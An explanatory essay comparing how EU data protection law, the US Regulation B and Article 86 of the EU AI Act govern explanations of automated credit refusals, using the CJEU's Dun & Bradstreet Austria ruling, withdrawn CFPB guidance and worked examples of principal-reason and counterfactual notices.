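A bank can usually write several true sentences about the same refusal, but only some of them satisfy the law. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision, and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

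### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian woman, known in court as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which contradicted the decision.

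One Austrian court found the explanation insufficient, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to another court. That court's expert thought she should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert thought the agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

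The Court of Justice of the European Union chose a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). Under the ruling, CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and understandable to her, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It must also let her see which of her data the agency used.

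The Court comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations in the judgment, though it doesn't use the term. It says the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that counterfactuals could meet the GDPR's requirements. But the Court allows this kind of explanation without requiring it. A single counterfactual may not be enough, because an applicant who is told "You would have been approved if your income had been 50,000" doesn't learn that the bank also used her savings.

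A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The Austrian court also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation matches the real decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give her a general right to do so. She can check that her personal data are correct, and the agency must explain why the real result differed from the one it gave her. A false explanation breaches the GDPR, but CK may need an authority or a court to find out that it is false.

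### Principal reasons

Within 30 days of receiving a complete application, a US lender that refuses it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator, publishes this rule as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. The reasons must include the principal ones, and it is not enough to write that the applicant failed to reach the minimum score.

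The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons in a refusal notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A reason can be as brief as "length of residence", without saying that the residence was too short. The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, although the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

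The commentary does not require a particular method of choosing reasons, but it describes two that are acceptable. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either among people who only just passed or among all applicants. In the first loan model, the applicant gets 4 points for her income of 40 and 1 point for her savings of 5. The averages in this table are invented.

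| Comparison group | Average points for income and savings | Her shortfall in each | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 4.5 and 1.6 | 0.5 and 0.6 | Savings |
| All applicants | 5.5 and 1.2 | 1.5 and 0.2 | Income |

The bank would probably list both factors when there are only two, so the choice of method would change only their order. With the 22 features in the home equity data used by Mc Grath and colleagues, it could determine which four the applicant reads about. Neither method looks for a change that would have led to approval. If the applicant raised her savings to 8, the average among people who only just passed, she would score 5.6 and still not get the loan.

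### Withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It took the position that lenders may not use a model too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. An endnote adds that lenders using explanation methods that approximate a model after the fact "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which may be impossible for some models.

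*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) deals with lenders that tick the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably not be specific enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to give details, such as the type of shop, instead of just citing "purchasing history".

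Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, the day the regulator withdrew 67 guidance documents. The notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), cites a general policy against issuing guidance and does not dispute the circulars' content. It leaves open the possibility of reinstating some documents.

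The withdrawn circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own. Most of their argument came from Regulation B and its commentary, which still apply. After the withdrawal, lenders no longer have the regulator's stated view of how those rules apply to complex models, including the endnote about validation.

The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the duty to give reasons among the core changes. But one of those changes may make the reasons less useful, because Regulation B no longer prohibits a neutral criterion just for disadvantaging a protected group, unless the lender intended it as a proxy. An applicant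 who learns that such a criterion counted against her has less chance of challenging it under this regulation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, which for a loan is the bank, of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Programs that only carry out rules written by people fall outside the Act, so the small loan model would be covered only if a computer had learned its rule from past loans.

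The GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions in which a loan officer has the final say. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the judgment in CK's case already provides much of that right for fully automated refusals. Article 86 adds even less because the same Court held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

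It is less clear when people can start to use Article 86. Under the Act's original timetable, it applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until as late as December 2027. The proposed delay covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not the later chapter that contains Article 86. A bank could then argue that Article 86 covers no systems until the definition takes effect. For now, a refused applicant can rely more safely on the GDPR.

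### Three notices for the same refusal

Suppose that the applicant from the first loan model, who rents, earns 40,000 and has saved 5,000, receives a notice in each form. The first gives principal reasons:

> We have refused your application for credit. The principal reasons were your level of income and your level of savings.

The CFPB's sample form offers the wording "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but that would be inaccurate here because the model doesn't use the amount requested. The second notice gives a counterfactual:

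> We have refused your application for credit. We would have approved it if your income had been 50,000 and everything else had stayed the same.

The third combines them:

> A computer model refused your application for credit. The only information it used about you was your income (40,000) and your savings (5,000), which together were too low. It would have approved you with an income of 50,000, or with savings of 10,000, if nothing else had changed.

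All three statements are true of the model. The first would be equally true for someone who earns 10,000 and has saved nothing, so the applicant can't tell how close she came to approval or whether one change would be enough. The second gives her a target but leaves out the role of her savings.

The third notice leaves out combinations, such as an income of 45,000 with savings of 7,500. It also doesn't tell her whether higher values are safe, how long the bank will keep the same model, or what interest rate she would get.

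The next table compares the notices with each rule and includes a bare statement about the score. "Probably" and "possibly" mark interpretations of the legal text.

| Notice | GDPR | Regulation B | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your score was below our minimum" | No | No | Probably not |
| Principal reasons | Probably not, too little about how the model used the data | Yes | Probably not, the model's role is missing |
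| Counterfactual | Possibly, but savings are missing | Probably not, savings are missing | Probably not, savings are missing |
| Both | Probably | Yes | Probably |

(A full US notice also needs other items, such as the lender's address and a statement about discrimination.)

A refusal notice can name all the principal reasons and still not give useful advice. As in the public housing case, the applicant may have to change several things, or may be unable to change any of them.

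### The purposes of the two forms

Stating the principal reasons for a refusal justifies the decision, which Barocas and colleagues treat as a matter of procedural justice. A counterfactual helps the applicant with her next attempt, so a good one names something she can easily change, but the main reason for the refusal may be something she can't change.

Suppose the bank deducted 3 points from everyone who had lived in the country for less than five years. A newcomer who earns 50 and has saved 10 would score 5 + 2 − 3 = 4. "You would have been approved if your income had been 70" is true, but without the deduction she would have scored 7 and got the loan. The counterfactual suggests that she was refused because of her income and leaves out the rule she might want to challenge. Barocas and colleagues give race as an example of what a counterfactual can conceal in this way. A list of principal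 reasons would probably include her length of residence.

Both forms also depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Barocas and colleagues identify four, and the table pairs each with a reply from their paper or other work.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A change in a feature corresponds to an action | "Raise your income" could mean a new job, a raise or longer hours, with different side effects | Look for realistic combinations of changes |
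| The training data show which changes are equally large | One lender's data may equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, another's with $10,000 | Ask applicants what each change would cost them |
| Only this decision matters | Staying in a job to qualify for credit could mean giving up better health insurance elsewhere | Offer several counterfactuals |
| The model is stable and monotonic, with two outcomes | A retrained model may refuse the same application, or a larger raise may lead to refusal | Honour the advice for a set time, or state its limits on an explanation card |

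Wachter and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They suggested calculating a change in income together with a change of career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic situation. They also thought several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one.

Barocas and colleagues consider such replies promising but incomplete. Applicants may not be able to list everything that limits their choices. A bank could learn more about their health, families and plans, but it would then invade their privacy to give them more control over their lives. Offering many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, could reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model.

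Letting the applicant choose among several counterfactuals seems the best answer to the first three problems, because she knows her own circumstances and doesn't have to disclose them. If a raise would take six months of hard work, and six more months in her job would be enough without the raise, she can see that waiting is better. The fourth problem is different because she can't test the bank's model, so Günther and colleagues have a good case for making the provider responsible for saying what an explanation does not cover.

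Barocas and colleagues also propose that the law require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. None of the three rules clearly does so now. The GDPR judgment concerns the procedure behind the decision, not the one for choosing what to mention. They also suggest a legal duty to give explanations in the applicant's best interests, like a lawyer's duty to a client. That duty would prevent a bank from recommending savings just because it wants deposits. In addition, they suggest research on what people do after a refusal.

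### Whether anyone has to run the model

None of the three rules expressly requires a lender to test the text of a notice against the model. The GDPR and Regulation B do require the explanation to be true, because it must describe the procedure "actually applied" (GDPR) or the factors "actually considered or scored" (Regulation B). Article 86 requires explanations to be clear and meaningful. A false explanation could hardly be meaningful, but the article does not mention accuracy or testing.

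The endnote in the 2022 circular came closest to a testing requirement. Because it concerned approximations, it would have mattered less for counterfactuals, which a bank can check directly. Now that the CFPB has withdrawn it, lenders can choose how to make sure their reasons are accurate. The two methods in the commentary use points and averages, so a lender can follow them without testing a changed application.

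A bank that sends counterfactuals has little excuse for not testing them, because running the model once can show that the sentence is false. Principal reasons are harder to check, since no single run establishes which factors were "principal". Regulation B also makes vague notices safer for the lender. A language model that writes "your income counted against you" can get the direction wrong, as the small models did in the audit by Van den Bulck and colleagues. A notice that lists only "income" avoids this error but gives the applicant less information.
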